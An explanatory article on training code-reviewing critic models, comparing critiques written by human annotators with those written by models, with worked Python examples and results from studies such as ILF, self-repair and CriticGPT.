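# Training critique models for code from human feedback versus synthetic critiques

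## What a code critic is and where human work enters its training

A code critic, also called a critique model, is a language model trained to point out faults in a program. It takes in a task, usually described in a few sentences of plain English, and a program meant to perform it. It may return comments on particular lines, a verdict of correct or incorrect, a numerical score, or some mixture of these. Software teams use critics to review code before they merge it. AI developers also use them during training, either to help people grade a model's programs or to do the grading instead. Models now write code faster than people can check it, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for OpenAI's automated reviewer.

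Trained critics go back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which taught models to criticise short summaries by imitating criticisms that people had written. Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. Code later became the main testing ground because anyone can run a program and check whether its output is right, while no such test can settle a disagreement about whether a criticism of a summary is fair.

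### A small faulty program

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, print a convenient example. The task is to write a Python function that finds the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. A model produced this:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function sorts the list from low to high and adds the first three entries without discarding negatives or zero. It correctly returns 37 for the task's one sample, [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7], because that list holds only positive numbers. For [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5], it returns 3, but the right answer is 6.

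A good critic would output a sentence explaining that the function adds the three smallest numbers when the task requires the three smallest positive ones, and a verdict of "incorrect". A verdict can also be expressed as a score. Saunders and colleagues asked their model whether an answer contained flaws and used the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" to compute Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)). If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the answer gets a flaw score of 0.75.

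### Two skills and two errors

Discrimination is the skill of telling correct programs from incorrect ones. A critic also has to explain the fault well enough for someone to repair it, and a model can have one skill without the other. A model that answered "incorrect" to every program containing a sort would reach the right verdict in this example, but its answer wouldn't help anyone fix the program.

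Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, quantify the second skill with two probabilities: that a wrong program becomes right after its author (a person or a model) revises it using the critique, and that a right program stays right. They simulated a strong critic with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 and a weak one with 0.15 and 0.7, starting from a pool in which 10% of programs were correct. One round of revision raises that share to 36% with the strong critic (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) and to about 20% with the weak one. The second probability matters because a critic that leads authors to break correct programs undoes fixes from earlier rounds.

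Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can be better at judging answers than at explaining what is wrong with them. On summaries, their models were better at choosing between two answers using flaw scores than using the critiques they wrote, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. They took this to mean that the models have relevant knowledge that is missing from their critiques. That reading is plausible, but as they point out, a discriminator might recognise a careless labeler's writing style without having located any flaw. On simple addition problems, the models did better using critiques than using flaw scores.

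A critic can fail by missing a bug or by hallucinating one, which means reporting a fault that is not there. For the summing function, "this crashes if the list has fewer than three numbers" would be a hallucinated bug, because Python adds up however many entries there are. A critique can make such a claim alongside a true one, so it can reach the correct verdict and still contain a hallucinated bug.

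How often critics make these errors depends heavily on the code. Jin and Chen (2026) reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models frequently reject correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found that they also rejected correct programs, but much less often. Part of the drop came from fixing the benchmark, which had labeled some faulty programs as correct and so counted justified rejections as errors. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to provide an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs.

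Even these low rates can make many rejections wrong, because correct programs usually outnumber buggy ones. If 10 of 100 programs have bugs, a critic with Farrag's rates for the longer prompt would reject nearly all 10 and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be wrong.

Farrag's programs were short, self-contained functions. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on real pull requests (proposed changes to an existing codebase), each with one known defect, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. Those systems used models up to GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, so the best systems today can probably find more. A more durable finding is that good-looking comments are weak evidence that a reviewer detects defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, made comments that were useful 78.0% of the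 time but found 8.1% of the defects.

Fewer hallucinated bugs usually means more missed ones, because a critic that reports only what it is sure of will stay silent about real faults too. Trębacz and colleagues write down when a finding is worth showing to a developer. With p as the chance that the finding is correct, they want this quantity to be as large as possible:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here S is the time saved by catching a real bug, V is the time a person takes to check the comment, and F is the additional harm from a false alarm, measured in time. Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another ten minutes. Then the comment is worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be right. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. The trade-off is different for a critic that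 grades programs during training, because no developer has to read its false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitivity in such a critic that they would not accept in a deployed reviewer.

### How critics learn

Supervised fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further to imitate examples of the output its developers want. Saunders and colleagues trained their critics this way on human critiques.

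Other methods learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one task and a label saying which is better. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any answer, giving higher scores to the kind of answer that tends to be labeled better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. A second model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

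The "answers" that a reward model scores can be programs or critiques, and the two are often confused. A reward model that scores programs is itself a kind of critic, though it produces no written critique, whereas one that scores critiques is used to train a critic.

Researchers often measure a critic indirectly, by how much its critiques improve the programs another model writes. The usual yardstick is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues generated 30 programs per task to get a steadier estimate. If 3 of the 30 pass, the task contributes 10%, and pass@1 is the average over tasks. The general version, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k programs passes. With n programs of which c pass, it is the average over tasks of

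$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

so the same task, with 3 passes in 30, contributes 72% to pass@10. A critic that could reliably pick out the working program from ten would be worth a lot on such a task, even if it never explained anything.

### Four places where people can supply the material

**The task and its tests.** Somebody has to decide what the program should do and how to check it. The summing task comes from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a collection of around 1,000 crowd-sourced problems, each with a description, a solution and three automated tests, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*. A test that exposes the fault would call the function on [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and check that it returns 6. Writing that test takes some thought about what could go wrong. *Sum of Three Lowest Positives*, on the exercise site w3resource,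 sets the same problem with three sample lists, and the faulty function fails only on the list that contains a zero.

**The buggy program.** The function above has a natural bug, one that arose while a model was trying to write correct code. Chen and colleagues collected such programs by sampling from a small code-writing model and keeping the failures. An inserted bug starts from working code, such as w3resource's solution:

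```python
return sum(sorted([x for x in lst if x > 0])[:3])
```

CriticGPT, the OpenAI critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, learned mostly from bugs that paid contractors had inserted into code. For example, in a program that should keep only positive numbers, someone could insert a bug by deleting the check `if x > 0`. Changing `>` to `>=` would be subtler, because the program would still remove negative numbers but wrongly keep zero, and tests that don't include zero would miss the bug. Whoever inserts a bug knows where it is, which makes it easy to check whether a critic has found it. The risk is that people choose bugs unlike the ones models produce.

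Chen and colleagues asked human annotators to write critiques of one to four sentences that explained both what was wrong with the code and how to fix it, without including whole lines of code. For the summing function, an annotator wrote that the code adds the smallest three numbers instead of the smallest three positive numbers, and added, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." By that standard, "keep only the positive numbers" would be a bad critique because it gives the fix without saying what is wrong.

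**The judgement of the critique.** A second critique of the same function might read: "Sorting changes the caller's original list, and the function will crash on a list with fewer than three numbers." The first claim is true but minor, and the second is the hallucinated bug from earlier. A person comparing the two critiques should prefer the annotator's, and that choice creates a preference pair that can be used to train a reward model. Choosing between critiques is quicker than writing one, but it still takes some knowledge. A judge who doesn't know how Python handles short lists might well believe the claim about the crash and prefer the second critique.

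### What "without human supervision" leaves in place

Xie and colleagues describe their critic as trained "without human supervision", which is true in the sense that no person wrote or rated critiques for it. A model wrote the critiques, and their reward depended on whether the revised program passed its tests. However, the tasks and tests came from sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode, where human programmers compete. The researchers kept 18,820 of the initial 26,443 problems after removing the defective ones.

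| | Task and tests | Faulty answer | Text of the critique | Judgement of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | People wrote the questions; no tests | Mostly models | People | People |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowd-sourced | Model | People | The researchers, by hand |
| McAleese and colleagues | Tasks from ChatGPT's training data | Model code, mostly with bugs inserted by people | Mostly models | People |
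| Xie and colleagues | Programming-contest sites | Model | Model | Test results after revision |

(Chen and colleagues used the critiques to train a model that writes code, so theirs is a study of critiques as training data rather than of a trained critic.)

Claims to have removed people usually concern the last two columns, writing critiques and judging them. Models often produced the faulty answers already, even in work that relied heavily on human critiques. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 both as the teacher for its small critics and as a judge, so the model replaced people in both of those columns.

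When test results determine the reward, human judgement enters at an earlier stage. Whoever wrote the tests decided what counts as correct for every critique scored against them. If the tests for the summing function contained no zeros or negatives, the faulty version would pass. A critique that found the missing filter could then earn the same reward as one that praised the code, and training would not favour the accurate critique.

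Farrag found such a gap in the checking code released with Jin and Chen's study. The code defined the MBPP tests but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed, as did every reference solution. Even after an audit against the strongest public tests available, further checks found defects in 79 programs still labeled "correct".

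## Critiques written by people compared with critiques written by models

Running tests shows that a program fails, but someone still has to explain why. In early work on training with critiques, paid annotators wrote these explanations. Two studies from 2023 tried using models instead, and people's explanations did better in both. The models in those studies are now several generations old, and by 2026 researchers were fine-tuning critics on explanations written only by models.

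### Learning from explained failures

Chen and colleagues called their method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). They wanted to improve CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a code-writing model with 6.1 billion parameters, and they took their tasks from MBPP, the collection of short Python problems that includes the summing function. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample failing programs.** CodeGen wrote 30 programs for each of MBPP's 974 tasks. For about 321 tasks, none of the 30 passed the tests.
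2. **Have people explain the faults.** Annotators hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, looked at failing programs for a task, picked one that seemed easy to fix, and wrote down what was wrong and how to fix it.
3. **Have a second model repair the code.** This was another copy of CodeGen. The researchers fine-tuned it on 44 examples in which a person had written both the critique and the repaired program, and it then wrote 30 repairs for each of 128 other tasks, using the annotators' critiques.
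4. **Keep the repairs that pass.** The repair model produced at least one working program for 61% of the 128 tasks. The researchers chose one at random for each of those tasks, which gave them 78 programs.
5. **Fine-tune the original model** on the 78 programs, each paired with its task description.

The critiques help produce working programs for tasks where the model had produced none, but the last step does not use the critiques directly.

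Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for going about it this way. For a task t, they define a target distribution that gives each program x a probability

$$\pi^*_t(x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x,t))$$

where R is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A passing program is therefore e^β times as likely as a failing one. Training moves the model's own distribution, π_θ, towards the target by minimising

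$$-\sum_x \pi^*_t(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x \mid t)$$

Nobody can add this up over all possible programs, so the researchers estimate it from examples. Programs that pass count most in the estimate, but sampling from the model produced none for these tasks. Asking for a critique and then a repair is another way to find passing programs, and the repaired programs stay close to what the model already writes.

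The annotators also wrote a minimal repair for each critique. The researchers discarded an entry if the repair failed the tests, if they judged the critique wrong, or if the repair changed half or more of the program. That left 195 triples of faulty program, critique and repair. Each took 27 minutes on average and cost $23 for the critique and repair together.

By the paper's count, ILF used 122 pieces of feedback: 44 to train the repair model and 78 that led to the repairs it kept. That count excludes the critiques annotators wrote for the 50 tasks where every repair failed, so the method needed 172 in total.

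The content of the critiques mattered. Before any fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues gave CodeGen failing programs with matching critiques, and its repairs reached a pass@10 of 13.8%. When they shuffled the critiques so that each program came with one meant for a different program, pass@10 fell to 4.0%. Fine-tuning on the 44 examples raised pass@10 to 47%, although the repair model still did worse when a critique covered several bugs.

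### Replacing the annotators with InstructGPT

In the synthetic version, InstructGPT (text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022) wrote both the critiques and the repairs. Its prompt contained one or two worked examples. The table gives the results on 100 MBPP tasks set aside for testing.

| Programs used for fine-tuning | Who wrote the critiques | Who wrote the programs | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
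| None | – | – | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | – | People | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | – | People | 33% | 68% |
| ILF | People | Repair model | 36% | 68% |
| Synthetic, one example | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | 19% | 55% |
| Synthetic, two examples | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

Human critiques appeared to raise pass@1 by ten points, while InstructGPT's left it unchanged or lowered it. InstructGPT's critiques were certainly poor. Chen and colleagues read 50 critiques from each source, all of programs that had failed their tests. Of InstructGPT's critiques, 14% listed nothing to fix (such as "Great job!") and another 8% were unrelated to the fault. None of the human critiques had either problem. On average, the human critiques were 69 words long and addressed 1.8 bugs, compared with 24 words and 1.1 bugs for InstructGPT's.

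One task asks for the angle of a complex number and gives 0 and 1j as sample inputs. CodeGen's function combined them with `complex(a,b)`, which Python evaluates to −1, so it returned twice the correct angle. The human annotator noticed that the inputs should be added and said to replace the comma with a plus sign. InstructGPT's critique was to use Python's atan2 function, which doesn't accept complex numbers.

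The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the critiques, because it changed the source of both the critiques and the repairs. The source of the repairs could matter a great deal, since training on MBPP's reference solutions lowered pass@1 from 26% to 22%, even though they are working programs written by people. Chen and colleagues suspected that some of these solutions were too unlike CodeGen's own code to be easy to learn from. Their perplexity measurements, which show how surprising a text is to a model, supported this. More of the reference solutions had very high perplexity for CodeGen than did the human repairs or the repair model's. InstructGPT's repairs weren't part of that comparison and may have had the same problem. They were also often correct when the critique was wrong, so the critiques can't have contributed much to them. A cleaner test would have given both sets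 of critiques to the same repair model.

Fine-tuning directly on the annotators' repaired programs, with no critiques involved, gave 33%, three points below ILF's 36%. With 100 test tasks, a score of 36% has a standard error of up to about five points from the choice of tasks alone. Comparing methods on the same tasks makes the differences somewhat less noisy than that, but three points could easily be noise. ILF's ten-point gain over the untrained model is less likely to be.

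InstructGPT's result also depended heavily on the prompt, since adding a second worked example raised pass@1 from 19% to 25%. Chen and colleagues found that more InstructGPT feedback helped only modestly, and that even with feedback on up to 200 tasks, the resulting models fell short of ILF. They expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

The study is good evidence that an accurate explanation helps a model repair code and that a few dozen repaired programs can improve a small model, but it is weaker evidence that critiques have to come from people.

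### Explanations from programmers and from GPT-4

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared explanations of faults from different sources without training a model. They gave GPT-4 a failing program, the error message and an explanation of the fault, and asked it for a repair. GPT-4 wrote all the repairs and only the source of the explanation changed, so differences in who wrote the repairs could not affect the comparison.

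The researchers chose 20 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems in three levels of difficulty, and took two failing GPT-4 programs for each. They recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine-learning engineer. Each participant spent about an hour explaining the faults in five programs and received a $15 gift card. This gave every program two human explanations, which the researchers compared with two written by GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation.

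33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests when it used its own explanations, and 52.6% passed when it used the participants'. The rate rose from 43% to 62% on introductory tasks, from 19% to 46% on interview-level tasks and from 4% to 15% on competition problems. The interview and competition results come from three tasks each, because the researchers favoured easy tasks to save their participants time.

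The results varied more between programs than the averages suggest. Human explanations led to more working repairs for 20 of the 40 programs, fewer for five, and the same number for the other 15. Three of the 20 tasks account for about half of the overall gap. Results also varied widely between participants. For one program, one participant's explanation led to 25 working repairs out of 25 and another's led to none. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the gap could have been much larger or smaller with different tasks or participants.

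Accuracy seems to explain much of the difference. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. One program was supposed to name the candidate with more votes than any other, but it named a winner only if someone had more than half the votes. GPT-4 said the program should also accept exactly half, which would not fix the mistake. The human participants made errors too. One correctly noticed that a program considered a forbidden way of dividing some cards, but then suggested a starting value that would have made the program return negative infinity every time.

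The participants rarely gave the answer away. Only 2 of their 80 explanations contained pseudocode or blocks of Python. They were slightly more likely than GPT-4 to suggest a different overall approach, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

Participants could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and the instructions allowed them to use these. The study therefore compares GPT-4 alone with programmers who had access to GPT-4's explanations. It also didn't record how long participants spent on each program.

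### What has changed since 2023

Both results are dated, because Chen and colleagues tested a model from 2022 and Olausson and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Another experiment by Olausson and colleagues gives a reason to expect the human advantage to shrink. They had Code Llama, a small open model, repair its own programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The repairs worked 9.1% of the time when Code Llama also wrote the explanations, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 wrote them, and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. A better critic helped a great deal, even though it was a model and not a person. On this reading, people did better in 2023 because they were better at debugging than the models available.

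Models have since become much better at recognizing faulty code. InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of the failing programs, whereas the six newer models in Farrag's study accepted about 1% of buggy ones. The comparison is rough because the programs were different and Farrag's figure measures verdicts rather than explanations. The next section covers the CriticGPT study, which compared human and model critiques directly.

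### Critics that learn from other models' critiques

By 2026, researchers usually used model-written critiques to transfer a large model's ability to a small one. In this process, called distillation, a strong "teacher" model writes the critiques, and supervised fine-tuning trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. Two papers from 2026 did this with very different amounts of human checking.

In *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, Kumar, Maarek and colleagues (2026) wanted a free model to help students learning Java. They collected 85 types of beginner's mistake from published research and asked DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, for five examples of each. The model wrote both the faulty programs and the critiques. Each critique explained what was wrong in one part and how to proceed in another, without giving the corrected code. The first author, who teaches introductory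 programming, checked the feedback in all 425 examples.

The student model was a version of Code Llama with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained about 5 million added parameters and left the rest unchanged. They tested the model on types of bug that were not in its training data. The first author graded the results, and a second researcher cross-checked the labelling.

| | Untrained | Three examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
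|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the main fault | 20% | 54% | 61% |
| Gives a helpful hint | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| Includes a misleading suggestion | 83% | 60% | 47% |

Fine-tuning produced the best critic, but most of the improvement in finding the fault came from putting three examples in the prompt. The 61% needs some caution because the paper also gives accuracies of 49% and 52% for the two groups of bugs in the data, which can't average to 61%. The figures presumably measure different things.

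The critic misleads students in almost half its replies, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't ready for a classroom. Seven students nevertheless rated its feedback about as highly as ChatGPT's. They may have seen few misleading replies, since they saw feedback on only four programs, or they may not have recognised the ones they saw.

*Steer, Don't Solve* used less human checking and had a harder task. Its critics review the work of a coding agent, a model that does a job in many steps by running commands and editing files. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks what the agent has done for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the problem, and adds a sentence or two of advice. The advice isn't supposed to include code.

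Claude Opus 4.6, the teacher, wrote critiques of agents working on 500 training tasks. At this stage, a filter discarded only replies that were empty or lacked the expected format, so incorrect critiques could remain. The researchers also kept critiques from runs where the agent failed, reasoning that failure depends more on the agent than on the critic.

A different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged 132 critiques to measure how well the teacher's advice had carried over to the student. It found that 67% of the teacher's critiques, but only 29% of the student's, pointed in the right direction and were specific enough to act on. Another 53% of the student's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong thing. The student had learned to recognise types of error rather well, agreeing closely with the teacher on repeated steps, but was much worse at saying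 what to do about them.

A second round of training targeted this weakness. The student wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus picked the best and the worst. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique was both correct and clear and the worse one was incorrect, unclear, or both. They trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model.

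The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with hidden tests for the solutions. On its own, an agent using GPT-OSS-120B resolved 20.4% of the issues. Adding an untrained critic with 4 billion parameters lowered this to 16.8%. After fine-tuning on Opus's critiques, the same critic raised the figure to 31.2%, and with DPO it reached 34.8%. The best trained critic improved each of the six agents by between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points. The reported scores use the better of two settings for how often the critic gave feedback, which inflates them slightly.

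Training can therefore produce useful critics even when no person wrote the critiques and the paper describes no human check of each one. These critics still fall well short of their teacher, Opus. When advising the two agents that used Qwen models, Opus added about 18 points, while the small critic trained with DPO added about 6.

The small critic also learned some very basic skills. Before fine-tuning, a version with 8 billion parameters followed the requested format in 43.4% of its replies and invented commands in 19.3%. After fine-tuning, it followed the format in 85.8% and invented no commands.

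Another experiment shows why it is hard to judge a critique by whether the code improves. The agent using Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the issues when Opus could give detailed advice and 26.8% when the advice was general. But with detailed advice, the agent often copied Opus's code. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, more than 30% of the lines in its final solution came straight from Opus, which happened only once with general advice. Much of the extra success therefore reflected Opus's ability to write the code. Chen and colleagues' ban on whole lines of code guarded against such copying.

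Small critics trained on a stronger teacher's detailed critiques did slightly worse than those trained on general ones, with 12.6% against 13.8% for one agent and 24.6% against 25.2% for the other. The differences are only six and three issues out of 500, so the safest conclusion is that the detail didn't help the small critics either.

### Why ordinary review comments make difficult training data

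Public code reviews are a third source of critiques, besides annotators, who are expensive, and models, which make mistakes. Programmers have been reviewing one another's code in public for years, and their comments are free to collect. A standard dataset pairs each comment with a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. A critic can learn from the dataset's 117,739 training pairs by predicting each comment from its diff.

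Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, checked whether a model can reasonably be expected to write the comments it is trained on. Two postgraduate researchers read a random sample of 383 pairs of diffs and comments, and judged whether each comment was practical feedback that someone could be expected to produce from the diff alone. They labeled the 184 pairs (48%) that failed this test "misaligned". The margin of error is about five points either way.

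A misaligned comment can still be a good review comment. More than half of the misaligned comments, 98, didn't call for any change to the code. Most of these were questions, and others were remarks or acknowledgements. Another 61 depended on something outside the diff, such as another part of the file or an earlier discussion. The remaining 25 were too unclear or uncertain to act on. A reviewer may be right to ask "Why was this change made?", but learning to ask that question doesn't teach a critic to find faults.

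The comments that depend on missing information may be more harmful. Fine-tuning trains a model to make the original comment more likely. If the reason for the comment isn't in the diff, the model can't learn to infer it and can at best learn which comments are common. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that this leads to fluent, generic reviews. It might also encourage hallucinated bugs, because the model is trained to assert problems it can't see. Both effects are plausible, but the study didn't train a model to measure either.

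Some of these comments could become useful if the critic had more context. A reviewing agent that can open the rest of the project might find the reason for many of the 61, but the extra context would do little for the 98 that contain no request for a change.

Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried to filter out the misaligned pairs automatically with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They used several prompts, including one that explained their categories. The best results were only moderately better than chance, and explaining the categories made little difference. Showing the models the diff as well as the comment didn't help, although the right answer often depends on the diff. This suggests that the models relied on the wording of the comments. Both models are old, and a current one might do considerably better.

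Lin (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, notes that quality also varies because anyone can review code in an open-source project, however little experience they have. Lin proposed using reviewers' past work in the project as a signal of how good their comments are likely to be. That could help separate expert comments from poor ones, but it would not filter out questions, since experts ask them too.

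Another approach is to have a model rewrite people's comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) describes using a model to process 176,613 comments from the same source, dropping the irrelevant ones and rewriting the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite. The average clarity score, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, rose from 6.89 to 8.96 out of 10. But the rewritten comments became monotonous, with the word "consider" appearing 142,181 times in 170,718 comments. In a second version, the researchers rewrote only the 77,824 comments that the judge had rated as poor, which kept more of the variety and scored just as well for clarity.

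The researchers report that critics trained on the rewritten comments do better, and an earlier paper on the first version, *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), reported the same. They score written comments with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a generated comment shares with a reference. Uniform comments are easier to match, so if the references were also rewritten, the score can rise without the critic finding more faults. Kumar and colleagues ran into a similar problem with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Their untrained model scored 0.84 but identified the main fault only 20% of the time.

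Clarity is also different from alignment. The judge removed only 3.3% of the comments as irrelevant, and it rated "Why was this change made?" good enough to leave as it was.

Rewriting can change what a comment recommends. In one example, a reviewer asked, with some swearing, whether the code should use −1 or 0 for an invalid ID. The first rewritten version tells the programmer to return 0 and adds a reason the reviewer never gave. The second suggests a more explicit value or an exception instead.

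## Human rankings of critiques: how CriticGPT was trained

The annotators in the 2023 studies wrote critiques themselves. For CriticGPT, OpenAI's contractors mainly inserted bugs into ChatGPT-written code and ranked critiques of that code, most of them written by models. They also described each bug they inserted, but the critic learned from the rankings, not by imitating these descriptions.

OpenAI wanted the critic to help people, not replace them. RLHF depends on raters noticing when one answer is worse than another, and this gets harder as ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of RLHF and proposes giving raters a critic's comments.

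### Inserting a bug

The tasks came from the questions and ChatGPT answers that OpenAI collects for RLHF. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, took the largest block of code from each, and discarded the surrounding text. A contractor then added a subtle bug to the code and explained the problem as if they had just found it in a code review.

The paper illustrates this with a function that should make a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's version was correct:

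```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changed the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

When n is 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so both would pass a test that only compares the output. But the edited version repeats a single list three times, so, as the contractor explains, a change to one entry changes them all. Appending 1 to the first entry gives `[[1], [1], [1]]` instead of `[[1], [], []]`.

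Contractors also had to check that the bug wasn't too easy. They ran an existing critic on the edited code three times, and the critic had to miss the bug at least once. If it didn't, they tried a trickier bug. Suppose the critic catches a certain bug with probability q each time. The bug then passes the check with probability

$$1 - q^3$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one it catches 95% of the time passes in about 14%. The rule therefore removes most bugs that the critic almost always finds and keeps most of the others, including many that are only moderately hard. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce it strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. They replaced the critic twice during collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs as ones ChatGPT would miss and many others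 as ones an early CriticGPT would miss.

If the edits had left obvious traces, a critic could have learned to spot edited code without understanding it. To check for this, the researchers trained discriminators, models that only predict whether someone has tampered with a program. Small discriminators did badly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits weren't trivial to detect.

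The purpose of inserting bugs was to make critiques easier to judge. When raters compare two critiques of an ordinary ChatGPT answer, they don't know in advance what is wrong with the code, or whether anything is. They may choose the better-written critique, fail to check an obscure claim, or overlook a serious bug that neither critique mentions. A rater who has just inserted a bug can at least see immediately which critiques found it.

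### Ranking the critiques

The contractor who had inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the edited code. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- whether it identified the inserted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
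- whether it contained a hallucinated bug, which the form called a "fake problem"
- how concise it was
- how good it was compared with the other three.

The paper's example of a poor critique of the list function is a nitpick that the name `n_lists` isn't very descriptive, and it misses the bug. Contractors also explained their scores in writing, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14%.

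Having one person do both jobs has drawbacks. Contractors generally scored their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was better. They may also have focused too much on the bug they had inserted. ChatGPT's original code could contain another bug that the contractor hadn't noticed, and a critique that reported it might look like a hallucination. The question about other severe problems partly protects against this, but only if the contractor can recognise such a problem.

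### Learning from the rankings

The researchers next trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. At this stage, the reward model scored the critiques and no person read them.

ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same partly trained GPT-4 model, and CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less computing power. The reward model was trained on critique rankings and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as the computing budget allowed. CriticGPT therefore drew on more human judgement than its own contractors supplied, but the paper doesn't specify how much more.

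### Estimating the size of the dataset

McAleese and colleagues kept their dataset private and don't state how many examples it contains. They do list the total and average length of each kind of text in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Dividing each total by the average gives an estimate of the number of items:

| | Questions | Model critiques | Human critiques |
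|---|---|---|---|
| Code left as it was ("unmodified") | 528,000 ÷ 92.45 ≈ 5,700 | 5.2 million ÷ 225.55 ≈ 23,100 | None |
| Code with inserted bugs ("tampered") | 798,900 ÷ 109.58 ≈ 7,300 | 6.8 million ÷ 310.36 ≈ 21,900 | 916,000 ÷ 125.89 ≈ 7,300 |

This comes to about 7,300 human critiques and 45,000 model critiques, spread over about 13,000 tasks. The paper rounds some of the totals, so these figures could be off by a few per cent, but they fit the method well. They work out to almost exactly three model critiques and one human critique per task with an inserted bug, and four model critiques per unmodified task.

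One practical advantage of ranking is the number of comparisons it produces. A ranking of four critiques contains six preference pairs, so 13,000 rankings would give the reward model up to 78,000 pairs, or fewer if contractors scored some critiques equally. In Chen and colleagues' study, each human critique taught a model about one program. The 7,300 human critiques in OpenAI's dataset helped contractors judge about 22,000 model critiques, and the reward model could then score as many new critiques as training required.

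McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from code with inserted bugs, but by this estimate such code accounts for only 56% of the tasks. They may have used those tasks more often during training, or the table may cover a slightly different set of tasks.

### Searching for a better critique

PPO training led the critic to report fewer nonexistent problems, but also fewer problems overall, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. To correct this, McAleese and colleagues added a search called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews a program.

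CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlighted passages of code with a comment on each. The search makes the critic keep going after it would normally have stopped:

1. It inserts the marker that begins a highlight, which forces the critic to pick out a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search inserts the marker again at the end of each of these two, and the critic continues each one in four different ways, which gives eight longer critiques.
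4. The search again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, so the number of candidates is

$$4 \times [2 \times (4-1) + 1] = 28$$

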